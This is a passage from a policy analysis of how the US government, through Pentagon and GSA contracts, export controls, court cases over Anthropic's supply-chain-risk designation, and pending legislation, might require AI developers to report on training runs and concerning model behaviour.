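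The government can pressure developers by means other than contracts. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed on two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later.

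Losing most of a month's sales of a leading model would worry a developer far more than losing a military prototype. Officials might be able to make regular reports a condition of an export licence, or demand the information under the Defense Production Act, on which the Commerce Department based its 2024 proposal. A contract could still be a convenient place to set out the details, but the developer would agree because of officials' other powers.

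The dispute with Anthropic shows how far a developer may go in refusing the Pentagon. Anthropic's 2025 award had the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's, but the company would not give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic reported that its annual revenue rate rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. Harris and Cho see this as some evidence that the government's actions did not hurt the company much financially. Anthropic disagrees, saying they are "harming Anthropic irreparably".

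The courts have limited part of what the government can threaten. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

- On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one designation, along with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order that other defence contractors stop doing business with the company. She found that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and the law on how agencies make decisions.
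- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of defence contract work.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing in Washington on 13 October. Business Today found no ruling on the request when it covered the case later that month.

In practice, the Pentagon can stop buying from a company that rejects its terms but may not be able to organise a wider boycott. A court might see a dispute over training reports differently from one over surveillance, because the two would raise different legal questions. Even so, a well-funded developer negotiating with the Pentagon would know that another developer had refused it and kept growing.

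### What the Pentagon and Congress have asked for

The Pentagon has shown that it can push hard for a contract term when it wants one. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services and told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department pressed this demand even though it meant losing Anthropic, then the only developer whose model was running on its classified networks.

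The public record shows no similar effort to obtain training information. The known contract language may therefore omit it more because officials didn't seek it than because developers refused. The two aims can also conflict. A company that gives up its usage limits will probably want something in return, and an official under orders to move quickly could easily let it withhold information about its next model. The strategy accepted that trade-off in general terms, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

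Congressional critics have had other priorities too. Senator Elizabeth Warren gave Hegseth until 20 July 2026 to answer ten questions about the agreements with the eight companies. She asked how the department chose them, whether all eight had accepted the same terms, and what it had agreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also asked how it tests models and checks the targets they suggest. She did not ask about training compute or future training runs, but she did request the full text of every contract, which would reveal any reporting duty.

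These are reasonable questions for a senator to ask, since a faulty target list could kill people within days. But they suggest that Congress would put little pressure on a developer that turned down a compute account.

Recent laws come closer, especially on security. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the AI provisions of the annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to draw up physical and cyber security standards for AI and apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host it. Depending on how the department writes them, those standards could support inspections of training sites. The department must weigh their benefits against the risk of slowing AI development, and the January strategy suggests it will favour speed.

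The same act requires a common method for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, with assessments of its major systems due by January 2028. It counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. A developer's internal model would fall well outside that definition.

Another provision creates a steering committee to study where advanced AI is heading in the United States and among its adversaries. Figures on training compute would clearly be useful to the committee. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and at the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment under which the Pentagon would review developers' "preparedness frameworks" and "scaling policies". These explain how a company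 intends to manage dangerous capabilities, and several developers already publish them.

As of July 2026, the act for fiscal year 2027 did not look likely to go much further. Basumallik and colleagues found provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the House and Senate versions, but they describe this as reporting "within DOD" and mention no duty for developers to report training. The chairman's draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would also limit certain clauses in contracts for commercial products. If that limit covered AI services, it could make a new reporting clause harder to add. Congress usually settles the final text near the end of the year, so the details could change.

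A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would do more by requiring a reporting clause in every Pentagon agreement with a frontier developer, including existing ones. The developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights and seven days to report "materially concerning model behavior". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

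The wording covers any model that the contractor has developed or trained, so it appears to include models that the Pentagon cannot use. Reportable behaviour includes a large increase in hacking ability and progress toward automating AI research. If an unreleased model suddenly became good at either, the Pentagon would learn of it within about a week, which is more than any known contract term requires. But the developer would have to notice the change first, and the reporting section does not require advance notice of training or the compute used. It also has no provision for telling a foreign government.

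### Developers outside the contracts

A reporting clause in every military contract would still miss some of the most important training runs, because the Pentagon does not choose suppliers by ranking their models. Its May agreements with eight companies left out Anthropic but included Reflection, which, as Warren points out in her letter, had not yet publicly released a model.

Under the proposed terms, officials would hear about Reflection's early training runs but not Anthropic's. The information about Reflection could be valuable because the public would have no product to examine. But a rival state that received summaries on all eight suppliers might think it had a fairly complete view of American AI, even though Anthropic, a leading developer, was missing.

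The Pentagon could reduce this problem by making some duties outlast the contract. An agreement might require a developer to keep sending compute accounts for two years after either side ended it. Such a term would fit the Department of Defense's existing advice that officials settle in advance when each side can leave and what it will owe. Officials would then have a commitment to enforce, though a company that was suing the government might comply slowly.

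Civilian agencies offer another way to reach Anthropic. On 27 October 2026, the company announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Business Today reports that federal, state and local bodies get a 40 per cent discount on Claude and pay by use, with no minimum spend. The agreement covers sensitive but unclassified work and leaves the Pentagon's designation in place.

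This customer could become more important to Anthropic than the Pentagon was. Anthropic estimates that the agreement could save the US government $1 billion. If all of that came from the 40 per cent discount, agencies would pay $1.5 billion for use normally priced at $2.5 billion. That $1.5 billion is more than seven times the ceiling on the Pentagon award. Anthropic's estimate may be optimistic, and Business Today does not say how many years it covers.

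The reported terms cover price and access but do not mention training. GSA has already drafted a clause that would extend the "any lawful" use requirement to civilian AI purchases, and it could draft another on training notices that would apply to every company selling AI to civilian agencies. Anthropic might accept such a clause more readily from GSA than from a department it is fighting in court. If a developer sold nothing to the government, only a law could require it to report.
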